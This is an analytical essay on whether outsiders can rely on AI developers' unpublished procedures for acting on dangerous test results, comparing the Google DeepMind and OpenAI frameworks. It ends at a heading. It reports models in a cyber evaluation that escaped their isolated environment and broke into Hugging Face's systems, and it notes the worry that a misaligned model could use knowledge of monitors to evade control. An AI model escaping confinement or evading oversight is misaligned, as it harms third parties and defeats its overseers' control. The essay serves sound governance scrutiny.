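# Can outsiders rely on an AI developer's unpublished procedure for responding to dangerous test results?

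## What is a response procedure, and why would a developer keep it private?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A test of this kind is a dangerous capability evaluation. Some of these companies have also published a safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities the company tests for and sets out what it will do when a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.)

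A response procedure determines who hears about a worrying test result, who decides what to do, on what basis and by when, and who can reverse the decision. Frameworks describe parts of this procedure, but much of the rest stays inside the company.

### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Alder and hopes to release it in a month. The developer, the model and the scores below are invented. The developer's framework sets a capability threshold for cyberattacks, which is the level of ability at which Alder could help attackers do severe damage and so would need extra protection.

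To assess Alder's capabilities, staff might follow the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of large developers. They would start by using automated benchmarks to compare Alder with an older model that the company already considers safe, which takes a few days. If Alder looks much stronger, they would test it for the skills that attackers now need but lack, which can take up to a couple of weeks. The most demanding tests simulate long stretches of an attack from beginning to end.

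A developer also sets an alert threshold a little below the capability threshold, so that it has time to prepare before a model crosses the higher one. Suppose Alder's alert threshold is 12 out of 20 simulated break-ins, and Alder completes 14.

That score does not establish that Alder is dangerous, so somebody has to judge how close the model is to the capability threshold and what to do about it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls what comes next a "response plan". Most such plans consist of safeguards: training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. But if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the capability threshold, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. So a score of 14 could lead to new safeguards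 and a late launch, or to a new alert threshold of 16 and a launch on time. Either could be right. An outsider who knows only the score cannot predict which the company will choose.

Once the safeguards are in place, staff estimate the remaining, or residual, risk, and someone decides whether to accept it. According to the Forum's guide, the decision-makers typically have the authority to stop a release and are formally responsible for accepting residual risk. Some developers separate these decision-makers from the testers so that the testers do not work under pressure from the project.

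A developer also decides whether its own staff can use a model, which is called internal deployment. Before its release, Alder may already be writing code or checking experiments for the company's researchers. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before a model goes to outsiders, but not before staff use it. A procedure tied to the launch date can therefore leave a long period of internal use uncovered.

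### The six parts of a response procedure

The Alder case has six parts, and an outsider can mark any framework against them.

| Part | Question it settles | A possible answer for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which result starts the procedure? | 12 or more break-ins out of 20, by any version of the model |
| Who is told | Who learns of the result, inside and outside? | The head of safety the same day; the board within a week |
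| Who decides | Which person or body chooses the response? | A committee with no members from the launch team |
| Decision rule | What must the evidence show? | No release unless attackers hired for the test fail to get past the safeguards |
| Deadline | By when must the decision come? | Ten working days, with internal use restricted until then |
| Appeal or override | Who can contest or reverse the decision? | The chief executive, in writing, with notice to the board; any tester may object to the board |

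A gap in one part of the procedure can make the other parts ineffective. If a strict decision rule has no deadline, the company can put off the decision while its staff keep using the model. A safety committee is only advisory, whatever its title, if the chief executive can overrule it without leaving a record.

A developer can publish some parts of its framework and withhold others, or disclose only some details of a single part. Alder's developer could announce that a certain score on simulated break-ins starts the procedure without disclosing that the number is 12. Google DeepMind explains what an alert threshold is for but gives no figure, and it leaves the decision to accept residual risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer from the Centre for the Governance of AI objected that readers cannot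 learn who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Who depends on it, and for what

Governments have the most to do if Alder turns out to be dangerous, because they may need to warn hospitals and utilities before attackers have a similar tool. They need to know what would lead the developer to notify them, and how quickly it would do so. A customer, such as a bank that builds its fraud checks on Alder, wants to know whether the safeguards have passed a real test and whether the developer might restrict the model at short notice. Investors and insurers care most about who makes the decisions and who can override them, because a single executive may be able to accept a risk that could ruin the company.

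Even employees may not know how their company handles a dangerous result. The tester who recorded the 14 may never hear what the committee did with it, and she needs to know where to take an objection if the launch team explains the result away. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list staff with limited visibility, senior management and the board among the people who cannot tell whether a company follows its framework.

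Rival developers also rely on one another's decisions. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. If Alder releases a model with weak safeguards, the next company can argue that its own similar model adds little danger. Rivals therefore need to see the decision rule and some evidence that the developer applied it.

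The public bears the risk without having agreed to it. It needs less technical detail than the other groups, but it needs to know that someone with no stake in the launch could have stopped it.

### Reasons for keeping it private

The best reason to keep a response procedure private is security. If a developer publishes how its monitoring recognises attackers, they can learn what to avoid. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that describing the training that shapes a model's behaviour generally reveals no specific weakness, but describing the monitors and filters that catch violations may. They also worry that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use those details to evade control. Even private sharing carries some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247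 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

These reasons justify withholding a list of security controls, the test questions, and the names of individual staff whom an intruder might impersonate, but they give little reason to withhold the name of a committee. Homewood and colleagues rated the confidentiality of two dozen sources of information. They rated evaluation results, monitoring systems and system logs "high", and organisation charts and documents describing procedural steps and responsibilities "low". The ratings are their own judgement, and they had in mind a reviewer working for the company, so "low" does not mean suitable for publication. Still, most of a response procedure is the kind of material they rated "low".

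A developer may also want to protect trade secrets. Rivals could learn from its records that a launch is near, or how much computing power it devotes to its own research. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what parties to disputes can obtain from AI companies, explains that companies guard internal documentation closely because it reveals design decisions and organisational knowledge that outsiders would struggle to infer. This is a good reason to keep actual dates private, but a poor one for hiding a deadline such as ten working days from the trigger, because a rival cannot tell from the deadline when the trigger occurred. The Frontier Model Forum has published typical testing times for its industry without apparent harm. For secrets that lose value over time, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and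 the public after a short delay.

Legal risk is harder to assess. Suppose someone uses Alder to shut down a hospital's computers. A memo showing that the company knew of the danger and did too little might help prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues raise this risk in connection with outside reviews. A published rule adds to the risk because a claimant can compare it with what the company did. If courts punished every departure from a precise rule, even sensible ones, companies would write vaguer rules.

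Legal advice should stay private on these grounds, and perhaps the working papers on a disputed decision as well, but the rule itself should not. A company that hides its rule for fear of being caught breaking it is asking others to rely on a promise that it does not want anyone to enforce. A developer worried about sensible departures from the rule can publish an override and the conditions for using it. Embarrassment also explains much of the silence, though it justifies very little of it. Charnock and colleagues expect it to make developers reluctant to reveal weak internal processes.

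Protecting candour is a better reason for privacy. A tester may not write down her doubts if she expects them to be published. Staff may hold back even from a confidential reviewer, according to Homewood and colleagues, because they fear retaliation, their pay depends on the company's success, or they worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Some may move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may also examine itself less closely if it must publish what it finds. There is therefore a strong case for keeping minutes, drafts and dissenters' names private, but not the route by which a dissenter reaches the board, because publishing that route exposes nobody.

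The science of AI risk is also immature. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared AI with older industries, where nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents and drug regulators can demand trials. For AI, he wrote, there were no clearly dangerous systems to study and no record of incidents from which to estimate frequencies, and mature practice could take decades to develop. AI companies would not wait that long to release products. He therefore favoured "early release and iteration" for safety commitments too, with a company publishing a rough version, a "minimum viable product", and revising it as problems appear. On this view, critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions.

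The argument is a good one for the trigger and the decision rule. If 12 break-ins out of 20 turns out to measure the wrong thing, the developer should be able to change the test without a scandal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, but also that registering a test plan in advance can stop staff from adjusting the criteria to suit the result.

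Karnofsky, however, defends publishing early and imperfectly, not withholding. Outsiders can judge how quickly a framework is revised, or what happened to an open question, only by comparing published versions. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, which does well on the first of his tests. But revision can also remove information. An earlier text, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve a response plan, and version 3.1 names none. The immaturity of the science does not explain this omission, since a company can know which of its committees makes a decision without a mature theory of AI risk.

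### What publication cannot settle

If Alder's developer published all six parts, outsiders would know what should happen after a score of 14, but not what actually happened. The launch announcement could read the same whether the committee spent two days studying every test or the chief executive overruled it. Homewood and colleagues describe this as an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else.

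Developers also know more than outsiders about the evidence behind the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes performance on internal evaluations among the things that developers know and policymakers often do not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that what companies publish rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Internal deployment is even harder to follow because no launch draws attention to it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

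Charnock and colleagues accept that a reader cannot confirm a developer's report without access to the systems it describes. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can count against them if their claims later prove false. This reasoning holds only if the falsehood is discovered. If Alder's committee never met and no attack followed, outsiders would have no occasion to discover it.

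Companies in other industries get around this by opening confidential records to an independent auditor, who publishes a conclusion but keeps the records private. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI. A compliance review is a narrower version, in which an outsider checks whether a company followed its own framework. Either kind of reviewer would need the procedure in writing, including the parts the public never sees.

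## What do published frameworks say about who decides and by what rule?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework that covers the steps between a dangerous test result and a decision about release. Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company has since added several related posts. Both documents are about twenty pages long and deal mostly with how capable a model would have to be before it became dangerous, and what safeguards it would then need. The passages on who decides are much shorter.

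Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research group SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. Governance was one of their four headings. Checking for the six parts of a response procedure is a narrower test. It shows whether an outsider could follow a single worrying result from the trigger to an appeal.

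| Part | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The first outside release of a new frontier model; later versions only if staff think a gain in ability could undermine the earlier safety argument. No scores | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. No scores |
| Who is told | An unnamed governance function; governments in some cases, as an aim | An internal advisory group, then the chief executive; a board committee has "visibility"; staff can ask for a summary |
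| Who decides | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Decision rule | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Deadline | None | None, though urgent cases can take a fast track |
| Appeal or override | "Escalation procedures", without details | The board may reverse a decision; leadership may act without the advisory group; staff may report violations |

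Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes a score that would start the procedure or a deadline for ending it. They differ most on who decides. An outsider who objects to a release knows whose decision it was at OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind.

### How an assessment starts at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Staff run "early warning evaluations", tests built around particular threats, and combine them with other evidence to judge how close the model is to a capability threshold, which the company calls a "Critical Capability Level". Version 3.1 of its framework added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. The new tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that can get around basic oversight, but not cyberattacks.

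A footnote lets the company skip the assessment for small releases, such as to a few trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of these levels. This condition is cautious, since nobody has fully tested the model.

The rule for updated models is looser. Staff must repeat the full assessment only if the new version has gained meaningful abilities and the company also believes that the gain could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, set only the first condition. Suppose an update makes Alder a much better programmer. That improvement alone would have required a further assessment under the older text, but staff can now skip the assessment if they decide that better programming leaves the argument about break-ins intact. This spares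 them some pointless retesting, but they also have to judge what a test would find before deciding whether to run it. The company says it may run lighter versions of the tests to support that judgement.

Version 3.1 also broadened what an alert can be based on. Version 3.0 tied alert thresholds mainly to evaluations, except in AI research, where the company could use evidence of its own progress. In version 3.1, the threshold for any critical level may draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". Experts may notice something that a test misses, but a reviewer would later find it harder to establish when expert opinion changed than when a test score reached the threshold.

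### What a response plan commits the company to

Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind "will" assess how close the model is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with internal and outside experts "as needed". That work informs the "formulation and application of a response plan". The company therefore commits to having a plan but not to what it will contain, and the framework doesn't specify who will write it or by when.

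A response plan also does not necessarily delay the model that triggered the alert. The framework's glossary describes response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL" (a critical level). Under another clause, the risk from any model below the tracked and critical levels is acceptable for further development and deployment. Cyberattacks have no tracked level, so if staff conclude that Alder, with its 14 break-ins, is below the critical level, the company can release it while they are still writing the plan.

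The whole case then depends on whether Alder has reached the critical level, and the framework does not identify who decides that. The governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable only after a model has reached a level. A team could therefore avoid the governance function by persuading its colleagues that Alder had not quite reached the critical level, without having to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

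The option of moving the alert threshold, described earlier with Alder's change from 12 to 16, seems inconsistent with the company's own definitions. The glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels, yet the company may move one only if the model's capabilities remain "distant" from the critical level. A model that has passed a point just short of the critical level should not be distant from it. Both statements can hold only if the original threshold was in the wrong place, perhaps because the test was easier than the real task. Evaluators do make such mistakes, and they should be able to correct them. But the framework does not require the company to announce that it has moved a threshold and why, although a one-line public notice would let outsiders tell whether it was correcting a mistake or acting for convenience.

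Under Version 3.0, if a model crossed an alert threshold while "quite distant" from the critical level, Google DeepMind might, for example, add further capability assessments. Version 3.0 also allowed changes to alert thresholds, but in a passage about progress so fast that the safety margin was no longer adequate. Version 3.1 keeps that passage. Neither version required extra testing after an alert, so the change does not break a promise, but it replaces the example of further assessments with one in which the company may raise the alert threshold.

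### What counts as acceptable

The rules are firmer for a model that reaches a critical level. Staff develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. They also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company may release the model to outsiders only after the governance function has accepted the result.

Google DeepMind leaves the specific safeguards open. It explains that it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose measures once a model has reached the relevant capability level. This is fair, since a list fixed in 2024 would now be out of date against newer attacks. But it leaves outsiders with no earlier promise to compare the measures against, and the company will be choosing them when a finished model is waiting for release.

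The standard for approval does little to narrow the choice. Safeguards are adequate if they reduce the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". The company lists considerations that may bear on this, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, but it gives no weights and no maximum probability of harm. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Two careful committees could therefore follow the framework, read the same file on Alder and reach opposite decisions.

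The standard for security is more definite. For each critical level, the company recommends a grade of protection against theft of the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. But it can decide to accept a lower grade if it considers the protection adequate for other reasons, such as matching what other companies give similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

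### Three sentences on governance

The governance section of version 3.1 is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind says that its structure is "well-established and comprehensive", that it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and that the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The company's list of changes includes this description as an addition to the new version.

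The claim is correct in one respect, because version 3.0 had no governance section. But the earlier text was more informative than version 3.1 because it named three councils, and a reader could at least ask who sat on them. The three sentences in version 3.1 could describe almost any large company, and no outsider could show that they were false.

The company also says only that it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing would help safety. This may include test results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality.

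For Alder, these conditions would probably rule out any notice. The clause does not apply if the company judges the model to be below the critical level, or if the model has reached that level but the company is satisfied with its safeguards and so regards the risk as mitigated. It could apply only to a dangerous model still inside the company, or to one whose safeguards have failed after release. A government that wanted time to prepare hospitals and utilities would need to hear much earlier, when the company first learned that such a model was possible.

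### Stein-Perlman's objection

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety policies, objected in 2024 that version 1 of Google DeepMind's framework contained no commitments. The company described what it aimed to do and what it was exploring. For example, it aimed to test its models with every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

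Later versions answer part of his objection. Google DeepMind now states that certain releases "take place only after" approval, which is a commitment the company could break. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting risk with "for example", which left room for unwritten conditions, but version 3.1 removed those words. Google DeepMind had also called its approach to misaligned models "exploratory" and given no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 replaced that approach with a defined level that has an approval process. The company also says it will review its own adherence to the framework at least once a year.

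Stein-Perlman wanted a text that would bind the company, and progress toward that has been uneven. In the newer commitments, the company promises to carry out an assessment, have a plan and get approval from a governance function, but it still decides the substance of each step. For example, the yearly review of whether the company followed its framework goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", with no commitment to publish the findings. The company could therefore discover that it had ignored its own framework without the public finding out.

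### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI describes its procedure in more detail. Before deployment, staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. They submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside evaluators or human experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour.

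If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits to this information. The group may then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. This process would help an auditor, because each step should leave a document.

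The rule the group applies is less precise than the paperwork. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI does not say how unlikely such an event must be. Its announcement of the document, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework tells staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but publishes none of them, and it cautions that its long appendix of possible safeguards is not a definitive checklist.

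The group's conclusions are only recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms that it may renew, and its chair, who has the final say on any decision the group has to make. The framework states that leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

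The people who advise on whether a launch is safe are therefore appointed by the person they advise. This need not corrupt their advice, and making one identifiable person responsible has some merit. But it matters to outsiders whether a disagreement would become known. OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore notice that the group had advised against a launch that went ahead. The public would find this harder to discover. For major deployments, the company promises to publish the reasoning behind its decision, but it may redact or summarise that reasoning, and it does not specifically promise to disclose that leadership overruled the group.

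The board can reverse decisions, but only those it learns about. In December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of the framework, ETV Bharat quoted the company's promise that the advisory group would send its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". The 2025 text does not repeat this promise, but gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports. If the board has to suspect a problem before it asks for a report, it could miss problems it would have noticed by receiving every report.

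OpenAI's current framework omits two other details from the 2023 version. OpenAI had said it would evaluate its frontier models with every doubling of effective compute during training. It now ties most testing to deployment, and adds a test during development if forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. The 2023 version also created a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents. The 2025 version refers to the people who develop tests simply as "our team".

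That last omission became relevant in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders could not use the framework to tell which account was right. The 2025 text no longer promises that such a team will exist, so disbanding the team would not have broken it.

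### Models that only staff can use

Both companies apply looser rules to internal deployment than to public release, but they differ on where stricter rules begin. For misuse such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind considers its ordinary controls on employees enough, including background checks and access restrictions. For risks from misaligned models and automated AI research, it requires approval before "high-risk" internal deployment, which it defines as employees using a model in ways that could enable a severe threat, such as to build the company's security infrastructure or automate AI research.

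Version 3.0 applied the corresponding rule for AI research to "large scale" internal deployment. The new wording is better, since five engineers who let a model rewrite the company's security systems may create more danger than five thousand who use it to draft emails. But it is harder to check, because a reviewer could count users from the system logs, whereas identifying high-risk use would require knowing what those users were doing and what the company thought of it. Under either version, the company may keep developing the model without these deployment safeguards.

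OpenAI's framework covers AI agents that only its staff use if those agents substantially extend what the company's models can do. It sets two levels of capability threshold, "High" and "Critical". A model with High cyber capability needs security controls during development and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A model with High ability to speed up AI research needs only the security controls. At Critical, the company requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release.

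If Alder had reached OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, a few researchers could therefore use it before the misalignment safeguards were ready. OpenAI gives no number for "large-scale", so an outsider could not tell how many researchers would be too many.

### Critical, before the rewrite

OpenAI's rule for Critical capability is the plainest instruction in either company's framework. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For cyberattacks, one way a model can reach Critical is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

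When OpenAI published the rule in April 2025, it had not written a Critical standard for any category. OpenAI said it had no model at that level and expected to revise the framework again before any model reached it. The company was careful to call this an expectation, though readers could easily mistake it for a promise.

The expectation seems to have failed. In August 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated back to 2023, as its models approached or crossed thresholds first set out in it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to Astra, a new model then close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold and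 referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

This does not show that OpenAI broke the rule about halting. The rule requires the company to have "specified" Critical safeguards, but not to put them in the framework, publish them or get anyone to agree that they are strong enough. *Path to Astra* includes a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Under the rule, OpenAI must stop until it has decided for itself what would allow it to continue. Such a halt may still be useful because it forces somebody to write the standard down, but it gives outsiders much less than the word "halt" might lead them to expect.

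By late September, OpenAI was proposing a stricter requirement for itself than its framework contained. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". The company offered initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

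OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described three stages for a model: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. This requires reviews at more points than the 2025 framework, which had no general checkpoint between training and internal use. But the post is vaguer than that framework about who conducts the review. The company's determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group", and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

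"May" could just be loose drafting. The 2025 framework requires the advisory group to review the reports for every deployment in scope, and the November post does not announce any change to that. But the word could also mean that the group's review is now optional, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the procedure. The post does not make clear which reading is right, or whether it overrides the framework where the two conflict. Someone trying to establish OpenAI's rules at the end of 2026 would have to piece them together from a framework under revision, a set of early guidelines, a blog post and OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements.

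### Rules that depend on competitors

A developer can fully follow its own rule and still weaken its safeguards if the rule lets it consider what other companies have done. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider whether another public model has reached the same level with less effective protection. This is the argument, mentioned earlier, that a release adds little danger when a similar model is already available. The argument is sound for a single release but works less well across an industry, because every company can point to the least careful one. The framework also does not require Google DeepMind to announce that it has relied on this argument.

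OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. It may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would know that the standard had fallen and could ask for the evidence.

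Whether Anthropic would pause development now depends on its competitors. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and rebuilt the policy around two kinds of document, Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

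There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, and a pledge that a company's leaders would never honour is worse than an honest statement of what they would do. But the new rule is much harder for outsiders to check. Under the old rule, they had to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate for its model, which was already difficult. Now they must also judge how far ahead Anthropic was when it decided. That depends partly on rivals' unreleased models, about which Anthropic itself may be able to do little more than guess.

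## What can outsiders infer from the decisions developers have made?

Outsiders who cannot read a developer's rules can still watch what it does. A company may seem careful if it holds a model back after a dangerous test result, or careless if it releases the model. How much either decision should change outsiders' view of the company depends on how often careful and careless companies make that decision.

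### What a release or a hold reveals

Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model that completed 14 of 20 simulated break-ins, is either strict or lenient, and outsiders initially consider the two equally likely. Suppose also that after a dangerous result, strict developers still release in 60% of cases, because their safeguards are often good enough to justify it, while lenient developers release in 95%. These figures are also invented.

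Now imagine 100 developers of each type, all with a result like Alder's. Sixty strict developers and 95 lenient ones release their models, so 60 of the 155 that release are strict, or about 39%. Forty strict developers and five lenient ones hold, so 40 of the 45 that hold are strict, or about 89%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers:

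P(strict | release) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

P(strict | hold) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

Outsiders can infer much more from a hold than from a release. Strict and lenient developers both release most of the time, so a release lowers the chance that the developer is strict only from 50% to 39%. Lenient developers rarely hold, so a hold raises that chance from 50% to 89%.

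In practice, outsiders can infer less than this from a hold, because companies also delay products when they run short of chips or find a bug. Suppose developers of both types postpone 30% of the launches they would otherwise have made, for reasons unrelated to safety. Strict developers would then hold in 58% of cases and lenient ones in 33.5%. An outsider who sees a hold and doesn't know the reason should put the chance that the developer is strict at 63%.

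Some holds never become public. If Alder's developer spends six weeks improving its safeguards, tells nobody and then launches, outsiders see only the release and lower their estimate to 39%, although the full facts would have raised it to 89%.

Companies also choose which holds to announce. Suppose a developer decides ten times in a year whether to hold, and publicises one hold if it has made any. A strict developer will almost certainly have a hold to publicise, but so will 40% of lenient ones. Someone who hears about that hold, and nothing about the other nine decisions, should put the probability that the developer is strict at about 71%.

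Even if outsiders were certain that a developer was strict, they would not know who had made the decision or whether the same people would make the next one. The second test for each real case is therefore which of the six parts of the response procedure it revealed. Outsiders can also compare a decision with a rule the company published beforehand, but a rule that first appears in the company's explanation afterwards may have been written to fit the decision.

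### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their cyberattack skills, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to confine the models to an isolated test environment. On 26 August, it published a technical report that gives dates for many of its decisions, and its other posts give most of the remaining dates.

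| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 5–6 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes an affected system offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the break-in of 11–13 July, blocks the evaluation and informs Hugging Face |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models behind most of the activity |
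| Start date not given | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run of this kind, which it had held back for longer |

The June entry shows how little a published framework may reveal about who really decides. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes final decisions, but on-call staff dealt with this alert. They had traced it to the evaluation and, in OpenAI's words, "advised" that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they "determined" this. If the staff only gave advice, OpenAI does not identify who decided, and if the staff decided, they had a power that the framework does not mention.

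The break-in does not show that the advice was careless. A sensible rule can lead to a bad result, and the people on call may have lacked information that others at OpenAI already had. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this earlier behaviour was. This points to a failure to share information at least as much as a failure in decision-making.

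The decision to resume on 7 July is even harder to trace. OpenAI's technical report gives the date but does not identify who made the decision or any test that the rebuilt system had to pass. The company has since promised to clarify who can approve a restart, which suggests that this had not been clear enough.

OpenAI's accounts of the early signs also differ. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its post from the same day says "should have". The first wording suggests bad luck, whereas the second implies that staff failed to meet a standard. An outsider cannot tell which is right without knowing what the rule was in June.

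Almost everything known about the decisions before 7 July comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their own analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had little reason to invent its account of 27 June, because it embarrasses the company. The greater worry is that a company might leave things out of such an account.

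### The pause that followed

OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described the pause in the past tense. The company said it had wanted time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and that this had come at "great cost". It said its largest planned run would stay on hold until there was more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

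Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Axios added that outsiders had no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time in future.

Toner's standard is the right one, but outsiders can apply it only if they know what the company had to achieve before continuing. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the large run was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later and announced this on 1 September, explaining in a single sentence that new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not disclose who had approved the restart or what evidence had persuaded them.

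The pause is also weaker evidence of strictness than the Alder example would suggest. OpenAI's models had just compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure and another company's systems. A lenient developer would probably also pause to repair that kind of damage, if only to protect its trade secrets, so the pause is little help in judging whether OpenAI is strict or lenient.

### The thirty-minute rule

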